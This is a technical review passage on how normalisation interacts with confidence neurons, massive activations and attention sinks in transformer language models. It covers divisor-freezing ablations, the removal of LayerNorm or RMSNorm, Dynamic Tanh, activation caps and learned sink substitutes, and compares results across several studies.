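Researchers isolate the effect of scale in an ablation by reusing the normalisation divisor from an unmodified run. Normalisation then can't respond to the change, so any effect of the ablation that disappears must have worked through scale. This is the most direct test of scale control, and researchers have applied it to neurons, attention heads and massive activations. A more drastic version permanently replaces the divisor with a constant.

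### Total and direct effects

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to neurons in the last feed-forward block. A neuron is one coordinate of the block's intermediate vector. Its activation $n_i$ multiplies a fixed vector of output weights $w_i$, and the block adds the product to the stream. After this block, the stream passes only through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which turns the normalised vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

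Stolfo and colleagues replace the neuron's activation with its average $\bar n_i$, which changes the final vector $x$ to

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i$$

They then measure the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) in two ways. If normalisation computes a new divisor from $x^{-i}$, the average absolute change is the neuron's total effect, TE. If normalisation keeps the divisor of $x$, it is the direct effect, DE. The fraction $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates how much of the neuron's influence depends on scale. This estimate is rough because the direct influence and the influence through scale can partly cancel, and DE may then exceed TE.

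The method is simplest at the end of the network, where only one divisor has to be held fixed. A change in an early layer affects the divisors of all later blocks, so the experimenter has to choose which of them to hold fixed.

### Neurons that lower confidence

Stolfo and colleagues applied the test to "entropy neurons", also known as confidence neurons. These have large output weights but directly raise hardly any token's score relative to the others. This is odd, because weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron with little direct influence should have lost them.

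On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the two effects differed substantially, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop almost to zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no influence on the logits. The output weights of entropy neurons lie almost entirely in these directions. An active entropy neuron therefore makes the final residual vector longer without changing the part that determines the logits, and normalisation then shrinks that part.

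The shrinkage factor is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is now the norm share of the weakly read directions taken together. Suppose the leading token's logit is 4 above that of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. If the weakly read directions have a norm share of 0.8, the gap shrinks to 2.4 and the probability falls to 91.7%, but the ranking of tokens stays the same.

These neurons also respond to the input. Stolfo and colleagues built sequences in which 100 tokens of text appear twice, so that the second half is easy to predict. The average activation of four of the six neurons changed substantially in the second half. When they capped the activation of the strongest, neuron 2378 in the last layer, at its first-half average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence during the repetition. The neuron's activation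 also dropped when they forced an attention head that detects repetition to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches the head off.

On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. This is gating through normalisation in a trained model, because the scaling depends on the input, and it has the benefit of reducing the worst errors.

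Entropy neurons differ from gating by massive activations in that they lengthen the vector along about a dozen directions, rather than in one or two enormous coordinates, and act only on the final normalisation, after the last block. Stolfo and colleagues point out the closest connection themselves, which is that Cancedda had linked the same weakly read directions to the attention sink.

The mechanism also appears beyond GPT-2 and LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, the last of which uses RMSNorm. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) used similar criteria to select them in Llama-3-8B, where 96 of the 4,096 dimensions have little influence on the output. About 0.07% of neurons qualified, or roughly ten in the last layer.

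### Ordinary components also change the divisor

A scale effect is less remarkable if almost any ablation produces one. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each attention head's output from the final vector in GPT-2 Small. They measured the change in the correct token's logit twice, once with the original normalisation divisor and once with the divisor recomputed after the subtraction. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues saw no such difference for random neurons, perhaps because a single neuron adds much less to the vector than a head does.

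Much of this discrepancy may not matter for predictions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream vector by around 5%. All the logits then grow by about 5%, so a logit of 15 rises to 15.8 even if the head contributed nothing to it. Because the other logits grow in proportion, the model's probabilities change much less than one would expect from that logit alone.

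*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 Small's backup heads, which contribute more when the heads that normally do a task are ablated. It froze every LayerNorm divisor at its pre-ablation value, which would eliminate this increase if rescaling alone caused it. The backup heads kept 81% of the increase, so most of it came from a change in what the heads computed.

### Massive activations with the old divisor

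Su and colleagues applied the test to massive activations in two of their hybrid models, which use full attention in every third layer. At the input to each full-attention layer, they zeroed the four largest coordinates of the first token's vector. In one condition, RMSNorm recomputed its divisor after the zeroing, and in the other, it kept the divisor from before. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of finding information in a text, which total 512 questions.

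| Model | Unmodified | Zeroed, new divisor | Zeroed, old divisor | Four random coordinates zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.91% | 4.49% | 15.23% | 29.30% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.07% | 28.91% | 22.27% | 47.07% |

Both models lose about half their accuracy even with the original normalisation divisor, so they also depend on something the outliers contribute directly, most likely the sink's key.

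The difference between the two zeroed conditions is the effect of scale, and it has opposite signs in the two models. Letting the ordinary content grow back lowers the smaller model's score by another 11 points but raises the larger model's by nearly 7. On SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, keeping the old divisor raises the smaller model's score from 2.34% to almost its normal 30.47%, but lowers the larger model's from 41.41% to 19.53%.

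One possible explanation for the larger model's result is that recomputing the divisor gives the first token a key of normal length, which might still attract some attention, whereas keeping the old divisor leaves that key close to zero. Su and colleagues don't test this, and conclude only that normalisation changes the effects of deletion but doesn't account for the whole loss.

The test freezes only the normalisation step where the deletion takes place, so later steps recompute their divisors. It also lacks a size-matched control, because Su and colleagues looked for four other coordinates of comparable size to delete and found none at any of the 4,096 deletion points in either model.

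Su and colleagues also tried the reverse intervention, keeping the first token's outliers large between the full-attention layers, where they would normally fade. Average accuracy rose to 33.98% in the smaller model and 50.59% in the larger one. Similar edits to random coordinates, or to a token that was not a sink, made almost no difference. Keeping the outliers large also shrinks the first token's content for longer, so the gain could come from this change in scale. But the edit also changes the vector's direction, and they did not repeat it with a fixed divisor.

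### Replacing the divisor with a constant

A reused divisor can still differ between tokens. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the divisor with a constant in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 Small. He thought this might work because the divisor varies little between ordinary tokens. It is much larger at the first token and at the end-of-text marker, so he used a second constant for those positions.

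When all the divisors are replaced with constants at once, the model's loss either becomes undefined or stays well above 20, while guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. This is probably because LayerNorm corrects errors of scale. If one block's output is too large, the next normalisation step compensates, whereas dividing by a constant passes the error on.

The model can adapt if the change is gradual. Heimersheim replaced the divisors one after another while fine-tuning on about 500 million tokens. Towards the end he removed the second constant, so the first token had the same divisor as every other token. The best version reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a model with LayerNorm and equivalent fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, it scored 29.5% and the LayerNorm model scored 30.0%.

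Inputs to the value vectors were the most sensitive, and only they needed the special constant for end-of-text markers. This fits the idea that normalisation limits the size of a sink's value vector. If the first token's vector is ten times longer than the others and all share one divisor, its value vector can be ten times too long, and every head that attends to it copies that vector to other tokens.

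Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. From the start, they used a single constant for all tokens in each normalisation step. To keep training stable, they penalised differences between the standard deviation of a token's final vector and the typical value for ordinary tokens.

| Model | OpenWebText loss, fine-tuned with LayerNorm | OpenWebText loss, LayerNorm removed | Increase | Increase on filtered Pile |
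|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The increases on OpenWebText correspond to perplexities 1.5% to 7% higher. Further fine-tuning did not close the gap, which suggests that LayerNorm has a small but lasting benefit.

That benefit can be large on unusual inputs. The last column excludes texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the fine-tuning data. On the full Pile, a broad collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because a few sequences produced enormous errors. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. With a constant divisor, nothing limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding matrix, so the model can become extremely confident in a wrong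 token.

### First-token norms, sinks and confidence neurons

Removing LayerNorm almost eliminates the exceptional length of the first token's vector. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, this vector grows from about 500 to 3,600, mainly in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. They measured the length of whole vectors, not single coordinates, so they did not directly show that the massive activations had gone, although a vector of length 500 can't contain a value in the thousands.

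The attention sinks mostly remained. The sink ratio, with a threshold of 30% of attention, fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. A sink can therefore exist without an extreme vector length at its token, at least once the model has had time to adapt. It can also still scale down a head's output, because removing LayerNorm doesn't change the softmax.

Confidence neurons stop working when the normalisation factor is fixed, as the account by Stolfo and colleagues predicts. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after fine-tuning it to work without LayerNorm. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages increases the original model's loss but has no effect on the fine-tuned model's. A constant divisor doesn't grow with the vector's length, so adding length in directions that barely affect the output layer no longer scales down the logits.

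The model also becomes overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions falls from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rises to 0.034. The paper gives the original error as 0.0019 with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended value is probably 0.019. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the three neurons account for the whole change. Fine-tuning may explain some of it, since the neurons were already weaker in the fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm.

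### What a constant preserves

Baroni and colleagues' evidence shows that GPT-2 can learn to do almost as well without LayerNorm. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The original model does rely on LayerNorm's divisors, because it fails completely if they suddenly become constant. Fine-tuning lets the other weights compensate, much as it did when Kovaleva and colleagues removed BERT's outlier dimensions.

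The average divisor already includes any steady contribution from a residual sink. Fixing the divisor at that average therefore keeps the same shrinkage, even if the sink later disappears, and removes only the variation between tokens. A small increase in loss shows that GPT-2 can work without gating through normalisation, but not whether it needs the fixed rescaling.

Replacing the divisor with a constant may have removed little gating. If the divisor hardly varies between ordinary tokens, the blocks receive nearly the same inputs as before. This makes GPT-2 a weak test for newer models, whose divisors might vary more. GPT-2 dates from 2019, its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues checked it for residual sinks.

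### RMSNorm and the final normalisation step

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed RMSNorm from models with 1 to 30 million parameters that they trained on simple stories. Their replacement is a weighted mixture of RMSNorm and a fixed scaling:

$$g\,\frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\odot\gamma + (1-g)\,c\,h\odot\tilde\gamma$$

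Here $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are learned weights for each dimension, and $c$ is a constant that makes the two parts match as closely as possible at the start. The weight $g$ begins at 1 and falls smoothly to 0 after an initial warm-up. Most of the training happens during this transition, so the experiment lies between removing normalisation from a finished model and training without it.

Removing RMSNorm from every block, but keeping it before the output layer, raised validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5% compared with ordinary models. When the final RMSNorm was removed too, the total increase was 0.8% to 1.8%, but only with an extra penalty to keep the final vector at a set length.

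Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final step is special. While it is present, making the final vector $h$ longer doesn't change the logits, so training has no incentive to do it. Without it, the logits $z$ grow in proportion to $h$. If the correct token $y$ has probability $p_y$ and its logit leads all others by a margin $m > 0$, then

$$\langle \nabla_h \ell,\, h\rangle = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y \le -(1-p_y)\,m < 0$$

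where $\ell$ is the loss. The negative sign means that lengthening $h$ lowers the loss, so training keeps making the model more confident. The extra penalty stops this growth. Baroni and colleagues' penalty uses a target that moves with the data and so doesn't fix the absolute length, which might have contributed to their models' overconfidence. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL with a fixed target, its loss on the full Pile was 2.65 instead of 130.

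*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) tests a model the size of GPT-2 Small that uses sparsemax attention instead of softmax, so tokens can get a weight of exactly zero. Replacing all 25 LayerNorms with fixed scalings raised the loss by only 0.0087. This result comes from a single run, and the additional fine-tuning may have hidden part of the increase.

The test most relevant to massive activations would be to remove RMSNorm from a Llama or Qwen model, where the first token's divisor can be more than a hundred times that of an ordinary token. Kanavalau and colleagues say they did not test outliers on the scale seen in modern language models, and that robustness to them is an open question.

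## Training models with normalisation or outliers restricted

Removing the outliers from a trained model may break it only because its other weights developed alongside them. Researchers therefore restrict normalisation or outliers from the first training step. Two groups that did so in 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling essential for stable training, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a model can lose its massive activations, or its attention sinks, without harm.

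The approach goes back at least to 2024, when He, Noci and colleagues proposed an "outlier-protected" block without normalisation in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. The outliers they studied persisted even when LayerNorm had no learned weights, so they attributed them to the normalisation itself. According to Qiu and colleagues, these outliers occur in fixed dimensions and have no direct link to attention sinks, which makes them closer to residual sinks than to massive activations.

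### The two baselines

Qiu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on a model with 2 billion parameters, 28 layers and 2,048 dimensions, trained on 120 billion tokens. With ordinary pre-norm and softmax attention, it reaches a loss of 1.964 and its largest activation is about 6,000.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Their baseline has a perplexity of 10.1 on web text, a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio of 46.0%. They measure the sink ratio on 64-token texts with a threshold of 30% of attention. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but they list 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which is 10 billion. The 5,000 may be a misprint for 50,000.

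Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so near a perplexity of 10, a change of 0.1 corresponds to a change of about 0.01 in loss. The two baselines can't be compared because the groups used different texts, but the changes from each baseline are roughly comparable.

### Replacing normalisation with Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) applies $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$ to each coordinate separately, so an outlier can't shrink the other coordinates. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, it turns the vector (1, 1, 1, 100) into about (0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 1). If the last input falls from 100 to 1, the other three outputs stay at 0.46, whereas under RMSNorm they would rise from 0.02 to 1.

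DyT still limits the size of a block's input, as normalisation does. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced DyT in *Transformers without Normalization* and tested it without the tanh. An image classifier with only the multiplier $\alpha$ reached 61.0% accuracy before training diverged, while the same model with tanh reached 82.5%. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a straight line capped at both ends also works, with an accuracy of 82.0% to 82.2%, against 82.3% for LayerNorm. For these image models, limiting each coordinate is enough for stable training without a shared divisor.

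DyT can also replace fixed rescaling. Zhu and colleagues found that $\alpha$, the one learned number in each DyT layer, closely follows the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs during training. It therefore rescales the whole layer roughly as a normalisation divisor rescales each token. If a model needed a residual sink only to shrink everything by a constant factor, it could learn a smaller $\alpha$ instead. DyT removes the adjustment for individual tokens, and with it any gating by outliers through RMSNorm.

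In both 2026 studies, the largest activation was much smaller with DyT, falling from about 6,000 to 73 in Qiu and colleagues' model and from 3,818 to 153 in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' model. This is expected, because once a coordinate is far into the flat part of the tanh curve, a larger value makes almost no difference to the next block.

Perplexity in the larger model was 10.0, marginally better than the baseline, but loss in the smaller model rose to 2.216. Qiu and colleagues list the increase as 0.259, although the difference from their ordinary baseline is 0.252. They probably subtracted the loss of another baseline, with gated attention, which gives 0.259. Either increase is large, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from 10.1 to about 13.

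Attention sinks remained under DyT, and the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. The first token still served as a stable reference point, though Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not identify how the model achieves this. DyT leaves softmax unchanged, so sinks can still scale down a head's output. Perhaps heads rely more on sinks when outliers can't act through RMSNorm. But the same group measured a higher ratio, 69.3%, after changing only the feed-forward block, so the increase under DyT is weak evidence for this explanation.

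### Why DyT results differ

The DyT result in Qiu and colleagues is also out of line with earlier language-model experiments:

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Learning rate, normalised model | Learning rate, DyT | Change in loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 billion | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | +0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 200 billion | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00 |
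| Chen and colleagues | 124 million | 147 billion | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | +0.03 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | −0.01 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 2 billion | 120 billion | 0.0043 | 0.0005 | +0.25 |

The most obvious difference is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at about 14 times the rate Sun, Canziani and colleagues used. Qiu and colleagues' DyT model diverged at this rate and still diverged at 0.001. It converged only at 0.0005, the lowest of the four rates they tried, so a lower rate might have worked better.

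The comparison therefore combines the removal of normalisation with a nearly ninefold reduction in learning rate. Qiu and colleagues do not report how the RMSNorm model performs at 0.0005. Too low a rate can raise the loss by itself. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' pre-norm model, training at a quarter of the usual rate adds about 0.16. Learning rates don't transfer exactly between training set-ups, so this figure can't be subtracted from the 0.25 gap, but it suggests the learning rate could account for much of it.

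DyT language models may also need adjustments that Qiu and colleagues do not mention. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the token embeddings by a learned number that starts at $\sqrt d$, or about 45 for a model with 2,048 dimensions. Without it, activations were too small at the start of training and the models trained poorly. RMSNorm would enlarge a small vector to the standard size, but tanh is almost linear near zero, so small inputs stay small.

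They also tuned the starting value of $\alpha$, which matters more in wider models. At 8,192 dimensions, the best values were 0.2 in attention blocks and 0.05 elsewhere. At 2,048 dimensions, they were 1.0 and 0.5, close to the usual default of 0.5. If Qiu and colleagues used this default, the starting value is unlikely to explain their result, but a missing multiplier on the embeddings might explain it.

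The table suggests that normalisation may allow faster training, but not that rescaling is essential. DyT does at most 0.03 worse than normalisation when the normalised model uses a learning rate of 0.0006 or less, and fails when the rate is several times higher. Any such benefit of normalisation need not involve outliers. RMSNorm keeps the size of every block's input constant even when a large training step changes the size of the residual stream, and this could stabilise training even in a model with no outliers. In image classifiers, however, Zhu and colleagues found that DyT with a starting $\alpha$ of 0.5 tolerated learning rates similar to those LayerNorm tolerated.

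Jiachen Zhu, the first author of the original DyT paper, also worked on the other two studies in which DyT did well, so the favourable results do not come from independent groups. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not report their DyT settings, so it is unclear whether they used the same adjustments.

Even in these studies, normalisation seems to have a small advantage. Chen and colleagues also developed Derf, which replaces tanh with the error function and adds a learned shift. In the smallest GPT-2 model, Derf and LayerNorm both have a loss of 2.94 on held-out text, compared with 2.97 for DyT. But on the training text, LayerNorm has the lowest loss at 2.948, followed by Derf at 2.970 and DyT at 2.982. Training loss follows the same order in all ten models they tested, including models of images, speech and DNA.

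Chen and colleagues suggest that Derf and DyT fit the training data less closely, and so overfit less, because they apply the same function whatever the activations are. Outlier-driven rescaling needs a function that adapts to the activations, so the gap of 0.02 to 0.03 is a rough upper limit on its benefit in this model, unless the replacements have other advantages that narrow the gap. Kanavalau and colleagues found a similarly small degradation in 2026 when they removed RMSNorm from small models during training.

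### Capping the residual stream

Qiu and colleagues also kept RMSNorm and restricted outliers directly by capping the activations in the residual stream. They did this in the ordinary model and in one with gated attention, which multiplies attention outputs by learned factors that depend on the input. The gates reduce attention sinks and massive activations but leave residual sinks in place.

| Cap on activations | Loss, ordinary attention | Loss, gated attention |
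|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 100 | Diverged | Not reported |
| 10 | Diverged | 1.960 |

In the ordinary model, the cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes during training. The gated model trained successfully even with a cap of 10. Qiu and colleagues conclude that disrupting the rescaling in attention is the main cause of instability, and that residual sinks also contribute to performance.

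The absence of activations above 100 cannot alone explain the divergence, since OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations and one of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' designs trains well with a largest activation of 92. The cap itself may contribute, because an ordinary cap passes back no gradient for a value above the limit, so training gets no signal through that value about how to change it. The high learning rate may also contribute, since Qiu and colleagues report trying lower rates only for models with DyT.

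A cap limits the raw size of an activation but not its share of the norm, so a model can keep strong rescaling under a low cap by making the whole residual stream smaller. In a vector with 2,048 dimensions, an outlier of 100 shrinks a background of size 1 to 0.41 of what it would otherwise be, and an outlier of 10 does the same to a background of size 0.1. The degradation of 0.003 in the gated model is therefore not a reliable measure of how much residual sinks contribute, even though they are the main outliers left to suppress.

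Capping may have reduced performance only slightly because rescaling by residual sinks contributes little, or because the model still rescales this way with a smaller residual stream. Measuring how much of the stream's norm comes from its largest dimensions in the capped model would help distinguish these explanations.

### Normalising what each block adds

Sun, Canziani and colleagues made it harder for outliers to accumulate by adding a second RMSNorm after each block, a design called sandwich normalisation:

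$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big)$$

In another version, they kept the output normalisation but applied input normalisation only to the queries and keys.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output normalisation added | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
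| DyT | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

In an ordinary pre-norm model, one feed-forward block can write a value of several thousand into the residual stream. With output normalisation, no coordinate of a block's update can exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, before the norm weight multiplies it. If the norm weights were 1, at least nine blocks would have to write to the same dimension for its value to reach 520.

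Learned norm weights can raise this limit, so massive activations can still occur. Gemma-3 models, for example, have them despite normalising their block outputs.

The added normalisation restricts accumulation, but outliers can still rescale the other coordinates because every block divides all the coordinates of its input by the same number. If the other coordinates have a size of 1, an activation of 520 shrinks them to about 0.12 of what they would otherwise be, compared with 0.02 for an activation of 3,818. The second RMSNorm also allows a new kind of rescaling, in which a large coordinate in a block's raw output shrinks the other coordinates of that output before they enter the stream. This lets a block reduce its own contribution without leaving a massive activation in the stream. The better perplexity is therefore compatible with the view that models benefit from rescaling.

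The version with query and key normalisation has no massive activations by the usual threshold of 100. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that massive activations serve mainly to influence queries and keys. This is consistent with what Su and colleagues found in hybrid models, where the outliers peak just before full-attention layers.

However, the change also means that the value vectors are computed from the unnormalised stream, so a massive activation could give the sink a huge value vector. The same risk may have made value inputs so sensitive in Heimersheim's GPT-2 experiments. Training may have avoided massive activations because they had become harmful, even if they would otherwise have had uses beyond the queries and keys.

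Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite OLMo 3 for this design. The related model OLMo-2-7B lacks massive activations, which suggests that the result may carry over to fully trained models.

### Changing the feed-forward and attention blocks

Qiu and colleagues restricted the roughly quadratic amplification in SwiGLU by passing one of its two projections through a sigmoid, which returns a number between 0 and 1. The block's output then cannot grow faster than its input. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 1,300, and the loss rose by 0.011.

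They attribute this drawback to weaker rescaling, and support this by showing that it disappears when the model has explicit gates. But the size of the massive activations alone can't explain it. In 2,048 dimensions with a background of size 1, normalisation shrinks the other coordinates to about 0.03 when the massive activation is 1,300 and to about 0.01 when it is 6,000, so the next block receives almost none of the token's ordinary content in either case. If rescaling is responsible, the relevant change is more likely in residual sinks, which can't be inferred from the largest activation. Alternatively, the sigmoid may be a less useful nonlinearity in a model without gates.

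Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried three other replacements for SwiGLU:

| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Two layers with GELU, a smooth nonlinearity | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Extra attention instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Massive activations also appear in the GELU model, so they don't require the multiplication in SwiGLU. In the last two designs, outliers build up gradually over many layers and stay smaller. These models also have higher perplexity, but this does not show that a model needs large outliers, because they have also lost much of their ability to process each token.

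Attention head size has an even stronger effect on sinks. Reducing each of the 32 heads from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.1% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 291. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from other keys. Perplexity rose to 11.3, partly because the model had less attention capacity overall. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, which restores the original total dimension, perplexity was 10.7 and the sink ratio was 11.0%. Small heads are presumably also worse at matching queries to relevant tokens, so these results don't isolate the value of sinks either.

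Qiu and colleagues also replaced all softmax attention with linear attention. Residual sinks remained, but the largest activation fell to 510, and the loss improved from 1.964 to 1.933. This is an exception to their general finding that models train less well without a normalisation step. The type of linear attention they cite, Gated Delta Networks, has its own gates, which may replace the scaling that softmax sinks provide.

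### Whether outliers are essential

The two groups' conclusions are about different things. Qiu and colleagues argue that rescaling matters, whether it is done by outliers or by something else. Their gated models perform well with smaller outliers, so on their account a model needs some way to rescale and uses outliers when it has no better one. Their wording is sometimes stronger. In *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Qiu describes outliers themselves as "essential mechanisms".

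Sun, Canziani and colleagues claim that massive activations and attention sinks can each disappear "without measurable degradation". They base this on the normalisation experiments for massive activations, and on models with explicit gates and models trained without short contexts for sinks. They measured only the sink ratio and the largest activation, so any of their models could still contain residual sinks. The conference version of their paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, puts more weight on the finding that changing the normalisation separates the two phenomena.

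Most of the experiments leave at least one route for rescaling open:

| Design | Rescaling through RMSNorm | Rescaling through softmax | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output normalisation added (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | Possible | Possible | −0.03 |
| Output normalisation with query and key normalisation (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | Possible in queries, keys and block outputs | Possible | −0.01 |
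| DyT (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | Impossible | Possible | −0.01 |
| DyT (Qiu and colleagues) | Impossible | Possible | +0.25 |
| Linear attention (Qiu and colleagues) | Possible | Impossible | −0.03 |

Only the DyT results directly contradict each other. If the result of Sun, Canziani and colleagues holds up, a model with 7 billion parameters does not need outliers to act through RMSNorm, at least while it can still use attention sinks. Neither group blocked both of these mechanisms without adding gates, so the experiments don't establish whether a model needs any rescaling.

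Neither group reports repeated runs. Two runs of the same design can differ because of random starting weights or the order of the training data, so without repeats it is impossible to tell whether a design is really worse by 0.001, 0.003 or 0.006. The loss spikes with a cap of 1,000 are further evidence of harm, but they come from a single run.

The evidence on the other side is limited by rounding. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report perplexity to one decimal place, so the improvement from 10.1 to 10.0 could mean a drop in loss of anywhere from almost zero to 0.02. An increase in loss of 0.006 would raise a perplexity of 10.1 only to 10.16. Their results therefore can't rule out increases as small as most of those that Qiu and colleagues report.

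A fairer comparison would train RMSNorm and DyT models over the same range of learning rates, with the embedding multiplier and several runs of each. It should also include a version of RMSNorm that leaves the few largest coordinates out of the divisor and caps them after the division. This version would still normalise activations, but a few outliers could no longer shrink the other coordinates. If it trained as well as an ordinary model, the benefit of RMSNorm would not depend on the outliers.

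## Training models with an explicit substitute

Restricting outliers shows how well a model performs without them, but not what function they served. To test a proposed function, researchers have also trained models with an added component that can perform it. If outliers exist to serve that function, these models should stop producing them. An outlier probably had a fixed role if adding a constant is enough to eliminate it, and was probably gating if only an input-dependent component works.

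### Learned keys, values and sink terms

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$, which every token can attend to like those of an extra token. The head's output has the same form as with a sink at a real token, $a_i v' + (1-a_i)\,\bar o_i$, except that $v'$ and the key that determines $a_i$ are parameters.

In one experiment, three small GPT-2 models were trained: an ordinary one, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, and one with added learned keys and values. All three performed equally well, but only the last had no massive activations.

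The extra token probably failed to displace massive activations because it passes through the same layers as any other token. Its key is constant only if its normalised vector is constant, and a massive activation makes that vector constant. The learned key goes directly into the attention head, so it doesn't need a massive activation.

Image models with extra "register" tokens behave like the GPT-2 model with a sink token. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in one register and nowhere else. The registers evidently supply constants, because replacing all register vectors in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four model sizes.

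GPT-OSS uses an even simpler substitute, a learned number $b$ that replaces the sink's score in the softmax denominator. This scales the other tokens' contribution by $Z/(Z+e^b)$, where $Z$ is again the sum of the exponentials of their scores. In measurements by Qiu, Huang and colleagues, massive activations and sinks at real tokens then disappear.

In both designs the parameters are constant, but their effect varies with the input. The sink in the earlier example, whose score of 9.1 keeps a head's output small until a token matches the query, works just as well if 9.1 is a learned number. These substitutes therefore preserve gating through softmax but make the massive activation unnecessary, which suggests that its role was to supply a constant key and a small, constant value. However, the only direct test of this is one experiment on a small GPT-2.

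### A learned vector before RMSNorm

PreAffine is the name that Qiu, Huang and colleagues give to the learned multiplier before RMSNorm in one of their modified models. It is a similar substitute for residual sinks:

$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(h) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot h)$$

Unlike the norm weight, $\lambda$ affects the divisor. With the largest reported multiplier, 7.19, a value of 5.4 in the stream has the same effect on the divisor as a value of about 38.5 without PreAffine.

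Qiu, Huang and colleagues added PreAffine to a 2-billion-parameter model that already had gated attention. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss fell from 1.957 to 1.954. In their 24.6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988 and the persistent stripe in dimension 304 disappeared. Outliers still surged in the first tenth of training and then shrank. They suggest that the model relied on these outliers until $\lambda$ had grown large enough.

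The PreAffine result shows only that the large number can be in the weights instead of the stream. It doesn't show whether residual sinks have a fixed role, because PreAffine amplifies whatever value the stream contains, and if that value varies with the input, the rescaling does too.

### From doing nothing to gated attention

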